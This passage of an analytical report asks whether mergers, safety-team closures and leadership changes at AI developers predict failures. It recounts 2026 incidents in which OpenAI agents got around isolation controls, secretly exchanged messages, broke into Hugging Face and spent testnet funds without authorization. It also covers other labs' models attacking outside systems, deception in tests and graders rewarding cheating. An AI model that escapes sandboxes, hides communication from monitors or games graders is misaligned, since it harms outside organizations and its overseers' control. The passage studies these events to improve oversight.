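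No one has identified a check that the Boeing merger weakened, and Hart-Smith was objecting to outsourcing. The change in who supervised the engineers acting for the FAA is a better candidate for an early indicator. But the complaints of undue pressure in Boeing's survey came seven years after that change. The FAA had also designed the program and gave dozens of other companies similar authority, and most of them have had nothing like the MAX crashes.

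The narrower sign therefore rests on one clear case and two doubtful ones, and it was partly derived from all three. That is too little evidence to estimate a likelihood ratio. The 8 in the example is illustrative, and the true ratio could be much lower.

One reason to expect a lower figure is that nobody searches the internal records of companies without disasters for objections as thoroughly as the House committee searched Boeing's. Suppose 24 of the companies without disasters in the invented example had overruled an objector and removed a check, but outsiders knew of only eight. The true ratio would then be about 2.7 instead of 8, and the risk for a company showing the sign would be under 8 percent instead of 20 percent.

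Coal mines provide better evidence for part of the sign. Gilje and Wittry studied what happened when the federal mine safety agency closed or moved inspection offices, or redrew its districts, leaving some inspectors much farther from their mines. Low- and medium-probability violations and productivity then rose significantly at mines owned by public companies, but not at those owned by private companies. There were only a few such closures and moves, and Gilje and Wittry didn't record whether anyone had objected. But the agency chose offices to suit its inspectors' travel times, so the condition of any one mine is unlikely to have influenced the choice, and the comparison includes mines where nothing went wrong.

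## Mergers, reorganizations and leadership changes at AI developers, 2019 to 2026

In the older industries, the most promising warning sign was the removal of a check despite a recorded objection from someone who knew the work, though the evidence for it was thin. Looking for that sign at AI developers requires dates, names and reporting lines. Companies announce mergers and board appointments, but changes in reporting lines often become public through leaked memos, so outsiders know more about ownership than about internal checks.

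OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, takes up more of this history than any other developer because it has reorganized often and its current and former employees talk to reporters.

### OpenAI's owners and directors, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. On March 11, 2019, it created a company under the nonprofit and capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first investors. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The nonprofit's board kept control, so on paper the change affected OpenAI's funding much more than who made its decisions.

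Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei says they left to pursue their own vision of how to build AI safely, and he has denied the frequent claim that they left in protest against the Microsoft deal.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, writing that he had not been consistently candid with it. Fortune (2025) attributes his return five days later to pressure from employees and investors. The directors had the formal authority to fire him but could not uphold their decision, and most of those who had voted to remove him left the board.

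It is unclear whether OpenAI lost a safety check that week. A law firm hired to review the affair concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said later that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Both accounts could be right, because inaccurate information about safety could have contributed to the directors' loss of trust. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had earlier criticized Toner for coauthoring a paper that implicitly faulted OpenAI.

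In May 2024, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee of the board, with Altman as a member. That September he left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. It can delay a model's release until OpenAI addresses the committee's safety concerns. The committee is the closest thing to an independent safety check in OpenAI's formal structure, because its members' careers do not depend on the people building the models. But they are part-time directors who rely on OpenAI's staff for most of their information.

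On October 28, 2025, OpenAI recapitalized. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and it dropped the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. The foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI said a simpler structure would help it raise money.

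Former employees had campaigned in April 2025 against an earlier plan for the nonprofit to give up control, and OpenAI abandoned that plan in May. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also obtained conditions, including that Kolter's committee would keep its power to halt a release. The former employees' objection was on record before the restructuring, and OpenAI changed its plan, although the attorneys general had more power over the company than the former employees did.

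### Safety teams at OpenAI, 2023 to February 2026

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it was integrating the work more deeply into its research.

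Leike complained publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). This is probably the best objection by a departing employee at any AI developer, because he ran the work and complained partly about something OpenAI could measure. OpenAI closed the team after its leaders had left, so he was describing the months before the closure and did not resign in protest against it.

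Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained there. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company became more commercial. He must have relied partly on information from former colleagues for the months after he left, but an approximate headcount is still more useful than another statement about culture.

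The lack of complaints from former OpenAI employees before spring 2024 is very weak evidence that they had no concerns. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After reporters revealed this in May 2024, OpenAI apologized and released most former employees from the agreements.

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Brundage said that neither was ready, that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that whether they were on track to be ready in time was a different question. He left largely because he wanted to publish more freely. The team's economic research went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and Brundage did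 not say where the other staff would go.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher whose departure became public in January 2025, called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He was criticizing the whole industry, so his remark is weak evidence about any particular reorganization.

Mission Alignment, a small team that OpenAI created in September 2024, lasted 16 months. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported on February 11, 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's members to other jobs and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI described the team as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. If that is accurate, the team could explain the mission but had no authority to stop anything, and its closure was less serious than it sounds in press accounts that call it the successor to Superalignment.

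A fourth group, Preparedness, mattered more to release decisions because it assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. Its first head moved to other work in July 2024. The second, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post by spring 2025 and become an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had consolidated safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal.

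### The July 2026 move of safety into research

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff in the week of July 6, 2026, that he was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis and reported to Glaese. The main account of these changes is *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), published in Wired on July 10.

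Zeff did not date the memo, so the move happened on or before July 10. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) puts the reorganization after Heidecke's exit in one sentence and before it in another. Zeff, who had seen the memo, wrote that the reorganization came first.

The order matters because of a security incident that same month:

- Around May, judging by a two-month span that The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports, OpenAI's agents began breaking into systems without anyone at OpenAI realizing it.
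- By July 10, OpenAI had moved its safety teams into research.
- From July 11 to 13, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's technical report.
- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, as Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, recounts.
- At the end of July, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team.

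OpenAI therefore did not move its safety teams in response to the attack. The move also probably came too late to explain why the agents escaped. At most, it could have distracted people who might otherwise have noticed the agents in the final weeks.

Chen attributed the change to OpenAI training models faster and releasing them more often, which he said made coordination on safety harder than ever. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He has a point, since a reviewer who first sees a model just before launch can do little except object. But reviewers most need the power to delay a launch when release cycles are short, and critics told of the change said that a safety team inside research has less leverage to block a product. Such a team does not meet this report's definition of an independent safety check, because its budget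 and its members' careers depend on the research organization.

It may not have been one before July either. The Next Web reported that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. Zeff reported no criticism of the reorganization from Heidecke. Earlier that week, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and acknowledged that it showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models.

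Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the Financial Times' account that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the Preparedness team's work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI reportedly called this "streamlining". On August 18 a spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

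As Constantin points out, nobody disputes that OpenAI divided the work by subject. People disagree about whether staff arranged this way still form a team. It is more useful to ask who now combines the assessments and can tell senior managers that a model is too dangerous overall. Jain is the obvious candidate, but in July she was an interim head at least two levels below Chen.

### OpenAI's executive departures

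OpenAI also lost much of its senior management in 2026. Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, went on medical leave in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). The product chief, the head of the Sora video project and the chief technology officer for business customers all left on one day that month. Simo gave up her job in July because of her health. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reported that by mid-August the former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had also left, and Denise Dresser was leaving after less than a year as chief revenue officer. Some employees considered the reshuffles a sign of instability.

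Most of these exits are poor evidence about safety. People fall ill, start companies and get better offers, and a chief revenue officer does not review models. The departures of safety staff deserve more attention:

- Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, left in the same week of July as Heidecke.
- Agarwal also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). If she still chaired the Safety Advisory Group, her exit may have mattered more to release decisions than Heidecke's, though it attracted less notice.
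- Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* notes that she was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist.
- David Robinson, a safety lead, had resigned by the time the head of computing, Sachin Katti, announced his exit, according to India TV News' *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15*.

Meanwhile Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gained authority. He took over the product teams during Simo's leave, and when she resigned he kept them and also became responsible for selling the products. A CNBC report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) called him the new second-in-command. Katti's successor also reports to Brockman. When OpenAI closed its separate robotics team in November, applied robotics went to Brockman and robotics research to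 Chen. According to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, OpenAI said that its general-purpose models made a separate team unnecessary, and Altman had urged staff to give up "side quests".

Brockman also made many of the daily decisions about security with the chief information security officer, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). If so, an executive responsible for products and sales helps decide how much delay OpenAI accepts for the sake of security. An outsider could not have learned this from any single announcement about his job.

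Frenkel and colleagues also describe the most relevant internal warning. Months before the July incident, two employees emailed senior executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go as quickly as possible to keep releases on time. The reporters saw the messages, so there is good evidence that employees objected. But the employees did not give their names, nobody outside the company knew about the emails until September 29, and the emails were about how the tests were run, not about the reorganization.

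### Google

Google ran two large AI laboratories until April 20, 2023, when it merged its Brain team with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, took charge of the combined unit, and Jeff Dean, who had led Google's research, became chief scientist. Google said pooling talent and computing power would speed up progress and help it develop AI responsibly.

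DeepMind had spent years asking for a legal structure that would give it more independence, but Google had ended those talks by 2021. It was therefore already fairly clear before the merger that DeepMind would not get that independence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google a few days after the announcement to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said that Google had acted very responsibly, so his departure was not an objection to the merger.

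In April 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams from the research division to Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people building the models. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its changes in 2024 and 2026.

The clearest conflict over a safety-related team at Google began in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, a leader of its Ethical AI group, said that the company had fired her after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said that it had accepted her resignation. Two months later it fired her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, for what it called violations of its code of conduct, and placed several responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, an engineering executive. Gebru and Mitchell were researchers and could not stop a product, so their departures reduced internal criticism more than they weakened control over product releases.

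### Meta

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and Meta, too, said it wanted them closer to the technology's development.

NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of new features for privacy and other harms. Meta said that automation would cover low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated ones. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization, again citing automation.

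These cuts resemble NASA's reduction in mandatory inspections more closely than any change of chief executive does, because they left fewer people checking the work. However, they mostly affected the review of Meta's apps, and checking whether an app mishandles photographs is different from testing a model for dangerous abilities.

Meta also changed its top AI leadership in June 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data company. It also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted a small group of highly paid researchers to catch up with competitors. In October Wang cut about 600 jobs from the division and told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

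Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, announced the next month that he was leaving to start a company, and later criticized Wang's lack of research experience. Unlike the people who objected on safety grounds, LeCun disagreed mainly about the science, because he doubts that large language models can reach human-level intelligence.

### xAI

Elon Musk and eleven co-founders started xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 the company had given up that status, apparently without announcing it. Reporters found out fifteen months later, so outsiders could not have used the change as a warning before then.

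On March 28, 2025, xAI bought X, Musk's social network. Musk said it made sense to combine their data, models, computing power and distribution. In February 2026, SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI, and he argued that AI would eventually need data centers in orbit. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal, so the mergers affected who funds the businesses more than who runs them. Outside shareholders have also been funding them since June, when SpaceX raised $75 billion on the stock market, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

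xAI had twelve founders, including Musk. Half of them had left by mid-February 2026, and others followed. Musk said he had reorganized xAI to make it faster and that this had meant parting with some people. One founder, Igor Babuschkin, left in August 2025 to invest partly in AI safety research, but he praised Musk as he left. The harsher complaints about safety at xAI came from former employees who spoke to reporters anonymously.

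### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees hold no Anthropic shares and elect a growing number of its directors, which makes the trust a check on investors. They elected Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joined the board in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, joined in April.

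All four are business executives, although Narasimhan, a doctor, has spent his career in an industry where regulators can refuse to approve a product. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left the trust in 2024 to work for the U.S. government, and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, joined it in 2025.

Anthropic's policy on dangerous models gives one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a formal role in approving training and releases. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, succeeded another co-founder in that post in October 2024. Kaplan has the standing to stop a release, but he owns a large stake in the company, so he does not meet the definition of an independent safety check.

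Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and he warned that the world faced several dangers, including AI. Outsiders could tell from the letter that he was unhappy, but he did not name a decision he opposed, so they had nothing specific to check.

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Frenkel and colleagues note that Anthropic, like Google, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed that its models had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. A transfer of this size meaningfully changes where the company spends its money. It adds people who fix weaknesses, but doesn't by itself give anyone new authority to delay a model.

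### Stock market listings

By December 2025, Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for a listing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after it raised $81.3 billion. OpenAI has not listed. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a reposted CBS report, calls Anthropic the first frontier AI lab to go public. That is true only if companies with other businesses are excluded, because Google and Meta have been public for years and SpaceX already owned xAI when it listed in June.

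The new shareholders got little formal power. The Tech Portal reports that the seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share, and that the trust elects four of the seven directors. Outside investors cannot take over the company or replace its board, so it has more protection from investor pressure than Boeing's engineers had.

Anthropic faces financial pressure as well as pressure from voting rights. It had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion at a yearly rate, so unless sales keep growing, a full year's revenue would fall slightly short of the payments due in that time. Anthropic is in no immediate danger, because it also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the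 end of September, before it sold any shares to the public. But it now has to meet the expectations of people who bought shares assuming rapid growth, and many employees own shares too.

Amodei argued on the first day of trading that the money would make it easier to resist such pressure. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe. Outsiders can check this commitment against later behavior only if Anthropic tells them when it delays something.

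OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026 and at first aimed to list in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Timeline Slips?*. In September Altman said the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By December 1 it expected to list in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that before then it was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors had shown less interest than it expected. OpenAI is therefore having more trouble than Anthropic finding investors, and it lost $39 billion in 2025.

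### New protections after the incidents

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks and would adopt new security protocols (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). A pause is not a structural change, because the people who start it can end it at any time.

On September 12 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see problems that a visiting inspector would miss. Whether they provide an independent safety check depends on who pays them, what they may publish and whether they can stop anything.

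OpenAI's treatment of the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack in the summer is a reason for caution. It admitted three, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI set the terms, limited METR's investigation to one week of the agents' two months of activity, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. They still produced a detailed 91-page report, so even limited access was useful.

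The table sorts the main events by kind. The last column lists only people who gave their names and criticized the change or the conditions that led to it.

| Kind | Date | Event | Named critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership or legal form | March 2019 | OpenAI creates its capped-profit company | Musk, in lawsuits from 2024 |
| Ownership or legal form | By May 2024 | xAI gives up public benefit status | None identified |
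| Ownership or legal form | October 2025 | OpenAI recapitalizes | Former employees, about an earlier plan |
| Ownership or legal form | November 2026 | Anthropic lists on Nasdaq | None identified |
| Merger | April 2023 | Google combines Brain and DeepMind | None identified |
| Merger | March 2025 | xAI buys X | None identified |
| Merger | February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | None identified |
| Top leadership | November 2023 | OpenAI's board removes Altman, who returns | Toner |
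| Top leadership | June 2025 | Wang takes charge of Meta's AI work | LeCun, on scientific grounds |
| Top leadership | April–November 2026 | Brockman takes over products, sales and computing at OpenAI | None identified |
| Safety or review staff cut, closed or moved | 2020–21 | Google removes the leaders of Ethical AI | Gebru and Mitchell |
| Safety or review staff cut, closed or moved | November 2023 | Meta breaks up Responsible AI | None identified |
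| Safety or review staff cut, closed or moved | April 2024 | Google moves Responsible AI to DeepMind | None identified |
| Safety or review staff cut, closed or moved | May 2024 | OpenAI closes Superalignment | Leike, on priorities and computing power |
| Safety or review staff cut, closed or moved | October 2024 | OpenAI closes AGI Readiness | Brundage, on limits to publishing |
| Safety or review staff cut, closed or moved | October 2025 | Meta cuts risk reviewers | None identified |
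| Safety or review staff cut, closed or moved | February 2026 | OpenAI closes Mission Alignment | None identified |
| Safety or review staff cut, closed or moved | By July 10, 2026 | OpenAI moves safety into research | None identified among its staff |
| Safety or review staff cut, closed or moved | End of July 2026 | OpenAI divides Preparedness work by subject | None identified among its staff |
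| Protection added | 2023 | Anthropic creates its trust | None identified |
| Protection added | September 2024 | Altman leaves OpenAI's board safety committee, and Kolter chairs it | None identified |
| Protection added | August 2026 | Anthropic moves about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy | None identified |
| Protection pledged | September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise embedded evaluators | None identified |

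## Whether such changes are usable early indicators for AI developers

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside computer systems without authorization. Nobody is known to have died, but the incidents provide a first chance to compare several AI developers' records of structural change with their failures. The four companies had very different records, yet all had incidents within months of one another, so the records did little to help predict which developers would have one.

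### The 2026 incidents

The most serious incident involved OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools and little human direction. According to OpenAI's technical report, by late May some of them had got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, and an internal team noticed. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff investigated and advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7.

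The agents were back on the internet the next day. From July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the intruders had also accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI's explanation is mostly technical. Its agents found flaws in the software meant to isolate them and kept trying to solve their tasks by means nobody had intended. OpenAI had been monitoring its models' written reasoning mainly when employees used them for coding, and much less during research tests. It believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

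One item in OpenAI's plan does concern structure. The company wants to clarify who can make which decisions in such incidents, including who can pause a test or shut it down. This suggests that these responsibilities were not clear enough in June, but OpenAI does not attribute that to a reorganization.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the on-call staff let the test continue. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the outside investigators could examine only July 7 to 13, which left out the June 27 decision. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a blog post, criticizes the company's report for including none of its employees' reasoning. METR, one of the outside groups, wants independent investigators to be able to interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause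 investigations*. The Columbia board could interview NASA staff, and much of what it learned about the agency's organization came from those interviews.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. They involved six runs and compromised three organizations, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). In one, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

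Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had breached another company and changed its internal systems. Google acknowledged an incident too. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, all three companies blamed misconfigured tests that had been left connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had worked their way out of their tests.

Meta's misconfigured test came from Irregular, an outside firm that builds simulated networks for AI models to attack. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also attacked real organizations during Irregular's tests. On August 14 Irregular published an account of what had gone wrong but did not say how many times this had happened.

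By mid-October the list on OpenAI's public page had grown to 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. In one, a model downloaded 147,451 rows of private data from an organization's internal system. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly.

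### Telling the developers apart

OpenAI closed, moved or divided safety teams five times between May 2024 and July 2026, and then had the worst known incident. This looks like support for the indicator, but two of the five changes came in July 2026, probably too late to affect what people did in May and June.

Anthropic's record looks like evidence against using structural changes as early indicators. Anthropic had closed no comparable team and had created a trust to protect its board from investors, so an observer who ranked developers by structural change would probably have put it among the safest. Yet its models compromised three organizations, and the first case went unnoticed for about three months.

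A warning sign can only distinguish between developers if some of them avoid the harm. All four of these companies had incidents, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio. xAI is not among the four, although it went through two mergers and lost more than half of its founders. Those changes could be a false alarm, or xAI may not have searched its records for incidents as Anthropic did, which would make it seem safer than a developer that searched.

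The underlying behavior is not unique to one company either. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British government evaluation in which agents from both developers took unauthorized actions online. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has suggested that OpenAI's automatic graders rewarded cheating they failed to detect, which made further cheating more likely. Other developers also use automatic graders, and a company could make this mistake without reorganizing.

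Irregular's role weakens the comparison further. Its mistakes led to incidents at three developers, so the three developers are not independent cases. The relevant organizational structure may have been Irregular's own, such as who checked its simulated networks before a test. Someone watching only the developers would have missed that, just as someone watching only BP's business units would have missed the problems with Halliburton's cement.

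The indicator might still be related to severity. OpenAI had an alarm and did not act on it, and it had 80 incidents to Anthropic's three, but these counts measure different things. Anthropic's count covers only cybersecurity tests that could have reached the internet, and six of those 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI's covers cases where it lost control of agents during testing. Without OpenAI's number of runs, nobody can work out whether its rate was higher.

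Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of "an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety, which has not been proven. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major developer had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points to OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, as Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. That decision about how to run a test is much closer to the harm than any merger or team closure.

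### The case for watching structure

Structural changes are attractive as indicators mainly because they are public, dated and hard to fake. For example, outsiders can see that a developer's head of safety has left, even though they cannot inspect its test environment.

Such changes are less public than they might seem. SpaceX's purchase of xAI was widely reported, but xAI had given up its public benefit status fifteen months before anyone reported it. OpenAI's move of its safety teams into research became known through a memo whose exact date is still unclear. In June 2026, an observer would have known that OpenAI had closed Mission Alignment, a team with no power to stop anything, and that Greg Brockman had temporary control of the product teams. Neither change pointed to a weakness in how OpenAI tested its models.

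Companies cannot easily fake the departure of a well-known researcher, but they can easily appear unchanged by keeping a committee that has lost its influence. OpenAI had an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board safety committee throughout the summer. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had an agreement with California attorney general Rob Bonta, from its 2025 restructuring, that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

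The board committee's best-known power is to delay a release. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Authority over launches may therefore be the wrong indicator if models can do harm during testing.

Insiders' warnings are a better argument for the indicator. The two employees whose emails Frenkel and colleagues described warned of much the same monitoring gap that OpenAI later identified. Their warnings were more accurate than any recorded objection at NASA or Boeing.

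Other employees had complained about security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report, cites five people who said staff had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where it tests models. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly and invests heavily in security.

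But these people were objecting to working practices, and their complaints would have been just as valid if OpenAI had never closed a team. The complaints also predate all five changes to its safety teams, so poor security at OpenAI, like the foam problem at NASA, seems to be older than the reorganizations that people now blame. This supports listening to insiders much more strongly than it supports counting reorganizations.

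### The case against

AI developers, like BP, reorganize so often that a change will precede almost any incident. Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI had at least eight notable changes to its ownership, top leadership or safety oversight, which is more than one every four months.

This objection rules out the broad indicator but is weaker against a narrower one that counts only the closing, moving or dividing of safety teams. Five of the eight changes were of this kind, and none of the five happened between October 2024 and February 2026. Because the narrower indicator can go sixteen months without a signal, it could at least distinguish one period from another.

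People also leave for many reasons. Jerry Tworek, who led the development of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, left to do research that was hard to do there. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, joined Anthropic, according to Dataconomy, so OpenAI lost a safety researcher and Anthropic gained one. An observer can partly correct for this by ignoring departures for health reasons, sales jobs and general disagreements about research. The remaining departures, by people who had safety duties and named a specific problem, are more informative but too few to support statistics.

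The hardest objection to answer is that closing a team may only move its work elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and nobody acts on them. Specialists who work alongside the engineers may have more influence.

The Hugging Face case offers some support for this. OpenAI still had its Preparedness team on June 27, yet the test continued despite the alarm, though the team may never have heard about it. After the attack, OpenAI adopted a new rule for its most severe alerts. On-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule changes decision rights more directly than dividing up the Preparedness team did, and it would not appear on an organization chart.

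The counterargument, as with moving safety into research, is that the work can lose its independence. In practice, this depends on whether the specialists can still delay a launch, and OpenAI has not published enough to show whether they can.

### Would the lag be shorter?

Earlier engineers had tested the Shuttle and 737 designs for decades, and experienced people stayed on for years after the cuts and mergers. The tested designs and the experienced staff may both have delayed the harm, because an organization can benefit for some time from good work that it would no longer do.

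AI developers have less of this protection because they replace their models within months, and a new model has to pass only the checks that exist at the time. This suggests the hypothesis that the loss of a real check at an AI developer should lead to harm within about one or two model generations, or months to perhaps two years.

The hypothesis makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

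- Serious incidents should become more common in the year after a developer loses a check, and the excess should then fade.
- Developers that release models more often should have shorter lags.
- Restoring a check should also reduce incidents quickly, whereas NASA or BP might have waited years to see a difference.
- Parts of the system that last longer than a model, such as old networks and shared code, should still fail after long delays.

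OpenAI's report contains one piece of evidence for a short lag. Some of the agents active in July had been trained during the weeks when agents could secretly exchange messages and reach the internet. After OpenAI blocked the old method of communication, the agents found a new one. Training had probably carried a fault in the spring's environment into the summer's models, and airplane manufacturing has no equivalent process because airplanes don't learn.

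The complaints about OpenAI's test environments suggest a longer lag, because some of those weaknesses may have existed for years before new models exposed them. This is closer to Reason's latent conditions, with a more capable model as the trigger. The lag would depend on how fast models improve as well as on when a check disappeared.

Delays in discovery also make the evidence less reliable. On June 26 an OpenAI model spent another person's test cryptocurrency, which had no real-world value, without permission. The company found out 91 days later, on September 25, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). A study that dated incidents by their discovery would overstate the time between a structural change and an incident.

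If AI moves so fast that the effects of losing a check appear within a year or so and then fade, OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team should have had little to do with the attack on Hugging Face 26 months later. Anyone who accepts this hypothesis also has to give up some popular explanations, including those that blame every incident on changes made in 2024.

### The narrower sign in three cases

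The table applies the narrower sign, the loss of an independent check over a recorded objection, to three events at AI developers.

| Event | Was there an independent check to lose? | Recorded objection | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
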